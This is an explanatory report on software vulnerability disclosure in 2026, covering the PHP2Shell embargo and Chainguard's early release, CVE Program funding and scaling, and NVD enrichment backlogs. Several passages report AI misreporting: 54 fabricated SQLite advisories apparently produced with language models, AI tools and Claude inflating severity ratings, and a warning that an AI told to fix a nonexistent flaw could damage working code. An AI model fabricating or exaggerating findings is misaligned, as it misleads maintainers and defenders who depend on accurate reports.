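The flaw had no disclosure deadline because PHP's own developer had found it. An outside finder would probably have set one, and the team would have had to choose an imperfect fix or explain why it had no fix. A project could also set deadlines for flaws it finds itself.

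The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, it reported a code-execution method with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that root cause the same day. The security company Wiz reported further ways to attack the flaw on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw; fixing it becomes the top priority |
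| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an exploitation attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers start circulating online |
| 20 October, 21:57 | Another company's decoys receive their first suspicious request |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software images containing the fix |
| 21 October, about 13:40 | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |
| 19 November | SecurityWeek reports fixes for seven more critical flaws |

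Developers paid by the Foundation worked on the fix full time, and eventually through weekends. It still took 71 days from the August reports, which was within a 90-day deadline. Under a strict 30-day limit, the details would have come out on 10 September, almost six weeks before anyone could install a fix, although Project Zero's exception for very large-scale harm might have applied. PHP2Shell supports both sides of the argument about deadlines, because two teams found the flaw on the same day and a well-funded team still needed ten weeks to fix it.

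Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts where the PHP team knew nobody. The team helped distributors adapt the fix for old versions that PHP no longer supports. It also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare so they could add rules to block attacks before release day. In the model's terms, those rules gave some websites part of the benefit of an installed fix before the public knew of the flaw.

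Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its working attack two days before the planned release. Calif deleted it, but copies spread, and the Foundation says the video sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit. A forum user who had also let the news out says in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* that they did not know about the disclosure restrictions.

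The Foundation brought the release forward by one day but could not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. Some of that work depended on volunteers, including Ondřej Surý, who prepared installable packages after the date moved, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

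### Chainguard's six hours

Chainguard, which supplies software images, received the patch early, like other distributors. It published images with the fix more than six hours before the coordinated release. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix in those images while all other PHP users were still waiting for it.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports how Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release. He said that Chainguard had found the flaw easily, that much about it was already public, and that several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He also said that disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of attacks, and that the images were open to everyone.

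Adermann replied that the vendors had reported only "people probing, trying to exploit", and that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Barnes points out that neither of them says exactly who was told, or when. Barnes sides with PHP, arguing that somebody is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it.

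Barnes is right that the rule needs a higher threshold than probing. But early release is a reasonable response to working attacks, and on the night of 20 October there was no agreed way to tell probing from working attacks. Dusch said that several of the exploit screenshots on social media came from tests on a specially modified copy of PHP, and that the same attacks had no effect on the standard image. A vendor that believed such screenshots would have had good reason to release early.

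No source shows that an attacker used Chainguard's six hours. But the decision moved risk from Chainguard's users to everyone else's users, who had no say in it.

### What the attackers did

Attempts to use the flaws began before the fix came out. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's CJ Moses, who dated the first attempt on the company's decoy servers to 17 October, three days before the leak became widely known. The date alone does not show whether the sender learned of the flaw from someone under the embargo or found it independently.

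OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached OffSeq's decoys about seven hours after the identifiers started circulating and about 16 hours before the fix. Over the first 48 hours, the decoys received attack attempts from nine addresses. Because the decoys were too simple to be attacked successfully, OffSeq could count the attempts but not tell whether they would have worked on a real server.

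Later accounts conflict over how widespread the attacks were. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* says that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass hacks was "largely averted". But the headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes the exploit as ravaging servers by 4 November, and Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) calls the flaws "widely exploited". Attacks may have grown in November, but neither description comes with a count of victims. The October accounts rest on more specific observations, so it is safest to conclude that attacks were real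 but that nobody has shown mass damage.

In a December piece, Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known victims does not settle the question, because many sites patched, went offline or were behind new firewall rules during the days when an attack was most likely. No one can say how much damage there would have been if they had all carried on as normal.

The first fix was also incomplete. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the November updates closed a gap in the PHP2Shell fix and corrected other critical flaws. Dusch had said in October that the same mistake could appear in many places in PHP's code and that missing even one would be a problem. A longer embargo might have given the team time to find the last gap, but details of the flaw were already leaking.

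### Warning vendors without giving details

The distributors and hosts could have planned better with an early public notice, like Project Zero's, that a serious PHP fix was coming.

Chainguard's experience is a strong argument against doing this early. By Lorenc's account, one of the original researchers told the company on 16 October only that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the flaw with its own tools and a frontier AI model given a basic prompt. Chainguard is a security company with an interest in showing off its tools, and it knew there was something to find, but attackers who read a public notice would know that too. If the PHP project had published such a notice a week after the August reports, attackers would have had about nine weeks to search.

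A notice a day or two before the release carries much less risk and still lets a host put staff on duty. PHP ended up doing roughly this when it announced the hour of its emergency release. An earlier notice might be safe for less popular software, but the image library's volunteers would have to judge how many people would start scanning the library.

In Copy Fail, distributors couldn't tell the one important change from all the others, so an early notice would not have solved the problem either. They needed someone to tell them which change to take. Kernel developers could do that privately on the day they merge a serious fix.

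### Giving one person the list

Dusch was a coordinator of sorts for PHP, handling communication while three developers, whom he names as Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub, wrote the fixes. That division of work probably helped keep a hundred vendors on one schedule for as long as it lasted. But OpenAI and Wiz were also contacting companies, and Chainguard first heard of the flaw from a researcher.

A coordinator with a single list of recipients would know who has the patch and who has a package ready. In the Chainguard dispute, the coordinator would at least have had a record of who heard about the early release, and could have ruled that night on whether the reports of exploits met the threshold. A company could still publish against a clear ruling, but it could then expect to receive its next patch late.

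For Copy Fail, one designated person could have spent the four weeks in April asking each distribution whether it had the fix. This job is easier than writing fixes because it requires patience and a list of contacts more than technical skill. Volunteers may not have time even for that, but they could ask CERT/CC to do it, though it may not accept the case.

The Foundation has also addressed the longest delay by changing how PHP handles disagreement. Its security team has begun to decide by majority, and a serious flaw with no agreed fix should now reach the Foundation's leadership much sooner.

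### Signing the evidence

Several disputes on 20 and 21 October were about whether a claim was true. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes a way to check such claims. An organisation that says it has reproduced a flaw signs its result, and the signature applies only to one exact version of the evidence. The result counts under the paper's strict test if the attack works on the vulnerable software, does not appear to work in a harmless comparison test, and fails on the fixed software where a fix exists. A separate organisation has to repeat the result.

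A person must then approve each disclosure. The approval covers specific text and recipients, and it expires. If anyone changes the text, the recipients or the evidence, the sender needs a new approval. AI systems can draft a notice or suggest recipients, but they cannot approve the disclosure.

Syed and Khan tested a prototype on 675 constructed cases. It accepted all 25 valid ones and rejected all 650 that broke a rule. When they removed the comparison tests, it accepted 75 invalid cases. This shows that the software enforces the rules they wrote, but they did not test it with real vendors under pressure. They also do not claim it would have prevented the early attacks on PHP.

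The scheme would reject an exploit that works only on a modified copy of PHP, because its tests name the exact software. Syed and Khan also separate observed attempts from confirmed compromises, the distinction Lorenc and Adermann were arguing about. But signatures would not have stopped Calif from posting the video or the forum user from talking, because neither would have gone through the system. Repeating every test also takes up time that people are already short of. It would be more practical to require signed proof only for the decision to end an embargo early, when a false claim could affect a hundred vendors.

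### Fixing flaws in public

If developers work on a fix in public, every vendor can follow it without a private list. Working in public also avoids the accidental leaks Stanley described, which could leave distributors with too little warning. A public process at least warns them all at the same time.

The fix for Copy Fail had been public for four weeks when the exploit appeared, but major distributions still had nothing ready. A public fix helps downstream vendors only if somebody labels it as urgent, which the kernel team prefers not to do.

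PHP2Shell is a bad candidate for public fixing. If it had been reported publicly on 11 August, attackers would have had ten weeks to exploit it in most of the world's web servers. More developers might have helped, but the earlier delay came from choosing between several imperfect fixes, and a public debate over them could have taken longer.

### Finders who do not know the customs

The kernel's arrangement relies most on the finder, who has to know that linux-distros exists, when to write to it, and that nobody else will. Public fixing relies less on finders because vendors can watch the project themselves, but a finder still has to know which details to leave out. A coordinator needs almost nothing from the finder once the report has reached the right project. Signed evidence would give finders a new set of customs to learn.

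This matters more now that newcomers get most of the credits for finding flaws, because many of them may never have seen an embargo. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that a private advisory on GitHub has no field for an embargo or disclosure date, so the maintainer and finder have to agree on a date themselves. If they discuss it only in messages, someone who joins the case later can easily miss it.

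GitHub could add the field and show the date and the sharing rules to everyone who opens the advisory. The kernel team could send its serious fixes to linux-distros itself, or ask the finder, on the day it merges a fix, whether anyone has done so. Either change would work for a person reporting their first flaw but would not have stopped Chainguard, which knew the customs and decided the situation justified an exception.

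## Giving each flaw an identifier

When a hundred vendors fix PHP at the same time, they need a common name for each flaw, which a CVE identifier provides. Without one, a customer who hears from two suppliers cannot tell whether they mean the same problem. The hospital's scanning software also searches by CVE identifier, so it can easily miss a flaw that has none.

### Who hands out the identifiers

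MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the CVE Program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds and oversees it. Most identifiers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), of which there were more than 530 by August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Organisations called roots recruit and supervise groups of CNAs. If a flaw falls outside every CNA's scope, the request for an identifier goes to a CNA of last resort. MITRE and CISA are both CNAs of last resort, and MITRE is also a root and an ordinary CNA.

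In the image library's case, CERT/CC assigned the identifier because it was already coordinating the disclosure. If the researcher had worked alone, the volunteers could have asked GitHub, which assigns identifiers to flaws in open-source projects, or she could have filled in MITRE's public form. A CNA can reserve an identifier during the embargo and publish the record on the agreed day, which is how PHP2Shell's two identifiers could circulate online before the fixes were out.

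### What counts as one flaw

The programme gives faults separate identifiers if developers could fix one without fixing the other. A missing length check in the image library therefore gets one identifier even if it causes a dozen different crashes, while missing checks in two separate functions get two. A flaw in shared code gets a single identifier no matter how many products include the code, so the library's record covers both the browser and the hospital's viewer.

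The CNA first has to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability. CNAs differ widely on this, so the number of records in the catalogue depends partly on which CNA is deciding. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* notes that the Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024 and then assigned identifiers to thousands of bug fixes. That fits its developers' view that almost any kernel bug may affect security. The curl team, by contrast, confirmed only five vulnerabilities among the 45 reports in Anthropic's batch.

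In the record, the CNA must describe the flaw well enough to tell it from similar ones, name the affected product and versions, give the type of flaw or its impact, and link to at least one public source. A severity score is optional.

### From a small office to 530 authorities

According to Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018), a few researchers at MITRE maintained the catalogue for a long time. The programme started in 1999, and MITRE published the 100,000th record on 24 April 2018. In 2026, the CNAs published about 100,000 records by mid-November.

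A central office would have needed a very large staff to do this. If checking and writing a record takes an hour, November's 17,223 records would take about 108 people working full time, and they would have to learn about each product before describing its flaw. Each of the 530 CNAs would handle only about 32 records if the work were split evenly, and many of the people doing it already know the code.

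The number of identifiers each CNA assigns varies widely. GitHub had published more than 7,000 by early August, which Madison Ficorilli of GitHub believed was a record for any CNA in a year. According to Gamblin's (2026) *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, MITRE published 1,293 records from January to April 2026, down from 1,823 a year earlier, because more than 400 CNAs now cover their own products. MITRE's share of the catalogue fell from about 11% to 6%.

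### Where requests get stuck

This arrangement works well when a flaw clearly belongs to somebody. But at the CVE Program's July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects and in components that other software depends on, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifier.

Suppose the two volunteers had stopped maintaining the image library five years ago. The browser company's scope covers its browser, not the library, and the viewer vendor may not be a CNA. The request for an identifier then goes to a last-resort authority whose staff have never seen the code and may have only an incomplete description of the flaw. They depend on suppliers to confirm it, but the suppliers have their own backlogs and may not confirm it before the disclosure date. Sometimes two last-resort authorities have to agree on which should act, and then transfer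 the record if an owner turns up later.

CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads that work, said the caseload was clearly higher than a year earlier. Recruiting more CNAs does little for abandoned code, because each new CNA takes responsibility for its own products. Some forum participants reported delays in issuing identifiers, although the forum's notes give no waiting times. Any delay will matter more under the shorter disclosure limits due in 2027, because a request that takes three weeks uses up about a quarter of a 90-day embargo but most of a 30-day one.

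### Two days in April 2025

On Tuesday 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, warned the CVE board in a letter that MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme would expire the next day. He predicted harm to national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. The journalist Brian Krebs shared a screenshot of the letter, and MITRE confirmed that the funding was about to lapse. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the public website would stay up but nobody would add new records after 16 April (*Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database*, 2025).

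That night CISA exercised an option to extend the contract by 11 months. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA announced the extension on Wednesday morning. Government Technology says the contract expired on Wednesday before CISA restored the money, but the CISA statement it quotes dates the extension to the night before. The catalogue has 3,993 records for March and 4,028 for April, with no sign of a gap.

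A stoppage would have left about 130 flaws a day without an identifier. At November 2026's rate it would leave more than 570.

### Who has paid since March 2026

The 11 months ended in March 2026 without another emergency. CSO (2026) reported that the CVE board had heard on 21 January that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond it. Its sources described the new arrangement as more durable. The CNAs published 5,923 records in March, the highest monthly total up to then.

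CISA remains the programme's only sponsor, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports, so US taxpayers still pay for the central operation. The CNAs pay for their own work. In April, Cerkovnik declined to give details of the contract but said, "Funding has never been an issue".

That is hard to reconcile with MITRE's letter unless CISA had the money and committed it late. If so, a bigger budget would not have prevented the scare, and it could happen again at any renewal. Cerkovnik also said in April that a shutdown at CISA's parent department was complicating decisions, including some about spending.

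### A foundation and two European catalogues

The scare prompted several alternatives, or at least drew attention to them. On 16 April 2025, a group of CVE board members launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that aims to keep the programme stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying for the CVE* says the foundation had found more than enough money to take over a contract worth $40 million, but this is one commentator's untested account.

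CISA opposes such a transfer, arguing that private bodies have conflicts of interest and would put shareholders ahead of national security. A non-profit has no shareholders, but its most likely funders are the companies whose flaws the catalogue lists, so the worry about conflicts is reasonable. It is also reasonable to worry that one agency can stop the programme by missing a deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports that CISA was considering more varied sources of funding in September 2025. Money from several governments would reduce dependence on one agency without handing the catalogue to industry.

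The European Union opened a vulnerability database to the public in May 2025 that uses CVE identifiers. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told a conference in August 2026 that it does not duplicate the American work. The database would preserve much information if the CVE Program stopped, but by itself it would not replace the supply of new CVE numbers.

Luxembourg's computer incident response centre started GCVE in April 2025. GCVE's numbering authorities can issue identifiers without asking a central office for a block of numbers, and existing CVE identifiers fit into its format. The authorities could therefore keep numbering flaws if the American CVE programme stopped, provided that vendors and scanning tools recognised GCVE identifiers.

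### 106,057 records in eleven months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles monthly totals from the programme's own files. They add up as follows.

| Year | Records published | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 30 November | 106,057 | +150% on the same months of 2025 |

Trackers differ slightly on when the 2026 total passed 100,000 CVE records. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by the afternoon of 13 November, while CVE.ICU had only 97,664 the next morning. Epoch AI's figures suggest a date around 20 November. The differences are too small to matter and probably come from how each tracker handles dates and withdrawn records.

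Forecasters' central estimates were far from this. In February, FIRST (2026), an international association of incident response teams, predicted a median of 59,427 records. In June, *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update* (Gamblin and Leverett, 2026) raised FIRST's projection to about 66,000. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) cites a September projection of 96,000 from CVEForecast.org.

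| Forecast made | Forecaster | Records expected in 2026 | When the count passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | FIRST | 59,427 | Early September |
| April | Gamblin | 70,135 | Late September |
| June | FIRST | About 66,000 | Mid-September |
| September | CVEForecast.org | 96,000 | Mid-November |

FIRST's February forecast also included a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673 records, which seemed very wide at the time. If December matches November, the year will end with about 123,000 records, slightly above the top of that interval.

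The forecasters' own account of the error is confusing. In May, Gamblin compared the first four months with a February forecast of 43,757, rather than the published median of 59,427, and concluded that the actual count was running 46% above forecast. FIRST's June update repeats that figure. Against the published median, spread evenly over the year, the excess by the end of April was only about 4%. The February forecast was therefore nearly right until then, and the large error came afterwards.

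### How much of the rise comes from AI

Up to April, the growth came mainly from more complete cataloguing. Gamblin found that GitHub published 4,313 records from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier. It had expanded its team and was assigning CVE identifiers to flaws it had previously listed only under its own numbers. VulnCheck, which assigns identifiers to flaws that no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 records to 837 over the same period. Together they added 4,339 records, almost exactly the net increase for the whole catalogue.

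Cataloguing does not explain the later rise in the monthly total, which tripled from 5,649 in April to 17,223 in November. GitHub had been publishing about 1,080 records a month through April and, judging by its total in early August, sped up little, if at all, after that. The number of CNAs grew by only about 6% between the end of March and August, while the monthly total doubled. If GitHub and VulnCheck had both kept up their early pace until the end of November, they would account for less than a fifth of the year's increase.

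The rest is not all due to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also lists other CNAs clearing their backlogs, the growing amount of software, and open-source projects getting sustained attention for the first time. That attention is hard to separate from AI, which has made obscure projects much easier to examine. Some forum participants said AI also helps people write CVE records, so part of the rise may come from records being written faster.

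Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching is behind "a majority of what we're seeing". Google's threat researchers wrote that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of discovery, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. Both companies have a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the timing and the accounts of maintainers whose inboxes filled up in the same months. AI probably accounts for most of the increase since April, but nobody can calculate its share because few records name the tool that found the flaw.

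Counts of officially credited AI discoveries are a poor measure of how many flaws are found with AI. VulnCheck traces 442 records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and Gamblin put AI-discovered flaws at under 1% in the spring. Both figures leave out flaws found by the many people who use a model and do not mention it.

The catalogue also lags behind what AI has already found. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers and listed 733 advisories with a CVE or GitHub identifier. One advisory can cover several findings, and some findings will never get an identifier because they are not vulnerabilities. But if even half of the remaining findings are vulnerabilities, this programme alone will add roughly 2,000 more records.

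CNAs and others who score new records rated 41% of them high or critical in 2025 and 50% in the first eleven months of 2026. These ratings are weak evidence that the flaws are serious, because AI tools readily exaggerate severity.

### Fifty-four invented flaws

In late July 2026, somebody used a new GitHub account to publish a batch of advisories, many of them about SQLite, a small database that many programs include. The security company JFrog investigated them, and *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were complete fabrications. The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

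Berger describes six of the SQLite cases. One advisory cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines in that version. Another credited a fix to a release that had not changed the relevant file. JFrog ran the test input from each of the six advisories, and none caused a crash.

Only some of the batch had reached the CVE catalogue, but those records spread quickly. The National Vulnerability Database listed several as critical. Red Hat first gave one of them, which described a flaw that does not exist, the maximum severity score of 10 and then lowered it to 7.6, which is still high.

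Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, learned about the records from outside analysts on the morning of 29 July. He wrote on the project's forum that MITRE had not tried to contact the developers (Hipp, 2026, *Fake CVEs against SQLite*). MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*). Coopersmith explains that MITRE and most other CNAs that cover other people's code work on an "honor system". They trust the requester because they often lack the money, software or technical details to check.

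People on SQLite's forum disagreed about whether this was MITRE's fault. One compared MITRE to a librarian who files what others write. Another replied that MITRE had assigned these identifiers as an ordinary CNA, so the programme's rules made it responsible for contacting the supplier and getting the records right. They also complained that MITRE often enters "n/a" for the affected product because the field is compulsory. The second view is more convincing, because MITRE issued the identifiers and was the only organisation that could have stopped these records before publication.

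Fifty-four false records are few compared with 100,000, and outsiders exposed them within days. But SQLite is famous, and its developers know its code extremely well. A false record about the image library might survive until the hospital's staff asked the volunteers for a fix that nobody could write. Berger also warns that an AI system told to repair a nonexistent flaw could search for a function that doesn't exist and damage working code.

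### Whether the programme can keep up

The programme's leaders are confident. Cerkovnik said in August that the programme "will find a way to scale". Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft was more cautious, saying that flaws were arriving "at an AI pace" while people were still processing them at a human one. Lisa Olson, also of Microsoft, thought that most regulators still wanted CVE to be the standard, but that the programme had to "rise to the moment" to keep a competitor from replacing it. Katie Noble, who sits on the programme's board and runs Intel's product security response, was the harshest, saying, "I don't think it is capable of keeping up at this point."

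Judging only by the number of records published, the optimists have been right so far. The CNAs published 12,252 records in August, when Noble spoke, and 17,223 in November, an increase of about 41%. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security pointed out at the forum that a discovery becomes a record only after people have reviewed and coordinated it. Those people evidently got more of this work done in November than in August.

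Output is a poor measure of what worries the critics, though, because a programme can publish a record number of entries while requests wait for weeks and more of the entries are wrong. In September, CISA proposed a framework for judging quality. Its possible measures include the share of records that meet set criteria and how often CNAs have to correct a record after publication. Mascellino notes that CISA attached no targets or deadlines to these measures. Mascellino's list also omits how long a request waits for an identifier, which would be the simplest test of Noble's claim.

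### One record for several flaws

CNAs could handle more flaws by grouping several into one record. Participants at the July forum raised the idea but did not agree on it.

Grouping flaws under one record would lose very little for some products. Gamblin reports that Mozilla patched 271 old bugs found with Anthropic's model in a single Firefox release, yet Mozilla published 176 CVE records in the first four months of the year. Most of those bugs evidently got no record of their own. Firefox users hardly need 271 records, since one update gives them every fix.

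Grouping flaws under one record works badly for shared code. Suppose the image library's next release fixes ten flaws, and the viewer's vendor adapts seven of the fixes to the older version it ships. If one record covers all ten, the vendor can't accurately describe the viewer as either fixed or fully exposed. If attackers are using only one of the ten, no one can flag that flaw separately. Grouping therefore makes sense for software that reaches users as a single update, but libraries need a separate record for each flaw.

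### Letting AI companies assign identifiers

In April 2026, Cerkovnik said AI companies should be better represented in the programme. By August the programme had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status, so they can assign identifiers to flaws their models find in certain software. Cerkovnik called this a pilot.

The two companies have advantages over a last-resort authority. They already hold the evidence for each finding and can see when two of their own findings are the same bug. They could also take on abandoned projects, where their models find flaws and nobody else is responsible. If they named the model in every record, analysts could start to measure how much of the growth is due to AI.

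But a company that sells a model for finding flaws benefits when the catalogue credits it with more of them. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger and Claude's inflated severity ratings are also reasons for caution. A sensible rule would let the companies reserve numbers freely but require the maintainer's agreement before they publish a record for a project that is still maintained. For an abandoned project, a second organisation could confirm the flaw.

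### Checking requests before publication

A few simple checks would have stopped many of the false SQLite records. MITRE would have caught three of the six that Berger describes by looking up the functions and line numbers in the version each advisory named. Comparing the claimed fix with the actual release would have caught a fourth, and running the test inputs would have raised doubts about all six.

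MITRE now handles few enough records that it could realistically check them all. It published about 320 a month in early 2026. At three hours each, the figure from the earlier triage example, checking them would take about six people working full time, plus time for the requests MITRE turns down. They could do this only for software whose code they can get, and would have to ask the vendor about closed products.

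A vendor could then keep a real flaw out of the catalogue by not replying. To deal with this, MITRE could wait a week before publishing the record with a label saying that the vendor had not confirmed it. The hospital's staff would know to check that the flaw was real before spending a day on it.

Berger notes that MITRE does not currently verify the identity of people who use its form. Doing so would also discourage hoaxes, but it would deter honest finders who want to stay anonymous. People who give their names could also still submit flaws that a model made up, believing them to be real.

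A project can get more control by becoming a CNA, as curl did in 2024. When someone on the forum suggested this to Hipp, he answered, "Yikes, that's a lot of process." Someone who had worked near a company's CNA team replied that joining is a chore but the routine work afterwards is light. The programme could shorten the application for small projects, or let a foundation act as the CNA for many of them. This would suit the two volunteers, who need a say over their own records without taking on many new duties.

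### Sharing out the catalogue

The most ambitious reform is to let several organisations run the catalogue together, roughly as GCVE does, so that no single expired contract could stop the supply of identifiers. Forum participants named this kind of federation among the areas where the programme most needed work.

More independent authorities would also make it more likely that one flaw gets two identifiers. If the image library's flaw had a CVE number in the United States and a different number in Europe, somebody would have to match the two before the hospital's scanner could treat them as the same flaw. Eigner said in August that nobody wanted several unsynchronized platforms, and she saw no current risk of two rival systems. Hoaxers could also take a false report to whichever authority checked least.

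A standby agreement would give most of the protection without these problems. ENISA or another root could keep a full copy of the catalogue and a reserved block of CVE numbers, to use only if MITRE had to stop. CNAs could then keep publishing under the same CVE naming system while the US government resolved the contract.

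## Adding the data that users need to act

The hospital's scanning software needs more than a flaw's CVE identifier to tell whether the viewer on its machines is affected. Analysts working for NIST have added the extra information to CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) since 2005. They fell badly behind in February 2024, and in April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add it to every record.

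### Taking one record through the database

The NVD copies each new record from the CVE List within about an hour. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes the next steps. An analyst reads the links in the record, labels them, and searches the web for other public information. The analyst then adds a weakness type, a severity score if the record lacks one, and a list of affected products. A second experienced analyst checks the work before publication.

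The weakness type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of kinds of defect. The image library lacks a length check, so an image can make it write past the end of a block of memory. The analyst would therefore choose CWE-787, "out-of-bounds write".

The severity score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight choices into a number from 0 to 10. One choice is whether an attack can spread beyond the flawed component. If it can't, version 3.1 of the system sets the score at

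6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. C, I and A stand for how much an attacker could read, change or shut down. The other four stand for where the attacker has to be, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account, and whether a user has to do something. If somebody at the hospital has to open the harmful image, the two parts come to 5.87 and 1.83, for a score of 7.8, or "high". But a website that automatically shrinks every uploaded photo may use the same library, and there an attacker needs no help from a user and can work over the network. That raises the score to 9.8, or "critical". Both scores describe the same flaw in the same code, and the analyst has to choose one.

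The analyst writes the product list using Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a scheme that gives every product a standard machine-readable name. The entry for the image library might cover every version before 3.4. If the analyst knows that the hospital's viewer includes the library, the list can cover the viewer too.

### What the scanner misses

The hospital's scanner compares its inventory of installed software with the product list in each flaw's record. If the list for this flaw includes the viewer, the scanner raises an alert. If the record has no list, the scanner finds no match, and its report looks the same as it would for a machine without the flaw.

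A missing severity score does less harm than a missing product list, because staff would still see the alert and could judge the severity themselves. Without the product list, they may never learn about the flaw. Scanners depend less on the NVD when their makers write their own detection rules, but those companies then have to do the analyst's work themselves.

The product list is also the slowest part to produce. In May 2026, the inspector general of the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, published a critical report titled *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database*. According to the report, product lists and severity scores together took about 80% of enrichment time, and analysts spent most of their time on the lists. If a product is not yet in NIST's dictionary of names, an analyst has to add it by hand. Even large vendors often format their own lists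 incorrectly, so analysts have to redo them.

AI adds to this work by increasing the number of records and by finding flaws in products that few people had examined before and that the dictionary is less likely to include. In April 2026, NIST's Harold Booth said the number of product names was growing, largely because of discovery tools built on language models (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

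### The slowdown of February 2024

On 13 February 2024, NIST warned of "some temporary delays in analysis efforts" at its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) while it set up a consortium to improve the database (*NVD News*, 2024). Analysis nearly stopped, and VulnCheck (2024) found that the NVD had not analysed 93.4% of the vulnerabilities that arrived between 12 February and 19 May. In April, VandenBrink (2024) warned practitioners that the title of his article, *A Vuln is a Vuln*, no longer held if "the CVE for it is after Feb 12, 2024".

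NIST blamed the growing amount of software and "a change in interagency support". The inspector general later reported that a larger company had bought NIST's enrichment contractor in January 2021, which made the contractor ineligible for a renewal reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but did not have a replacement contract until May 2024. CISA also gave nothing for 2024, after paying nearly $3.8 million, about half of the database's funding, in the 2023 fiscal year.

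NIST disputes part of this account. The inspector general wrote that the official overseeing the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST's lawyers replied that the division had asked, and that one-time transfers of about $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025 had covered part of the funding gap. They also complained that the report ignored the spread of AI and the surge in discovered flaws at about the same time.

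The missing contract explains the 2024 stoppage much better than AI does, because a rise in submissions would have lengthened the queue gradually instead of stopping the work in one week. But the rise in submissions, whatever its cause, helps explain why NIST never caught up.

### Missed targets

On 29 May 2024, NIST announced the new contract and said it expected to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the contractor, Analygence, would receive $865,657 and start work in the first week of June.

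About 13,000 records were waiting at that point. The inspector general calculated that analysts would have had to process about 6,200 a month to meet the target, but they had never processed more than 5,000. Even with every analyst trained and assigned only to enrichment, the office estimated a maximum of about 5,300. The target therefore could not be met even when NIST announced it, and the new team was not fully trained until November.

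On 13 November 2024, NIST conceded that its estimate had been "optimistic", saying its systems could not efficiently import data from outside suppliers. It also said it was addressing all incoming records. *On November 13, NIST NVD finally admitted the obvious* compared this second claim with NIST's own statistics for the week, which showed 1,136 records received, 510 analysed and 19,860 waiting.

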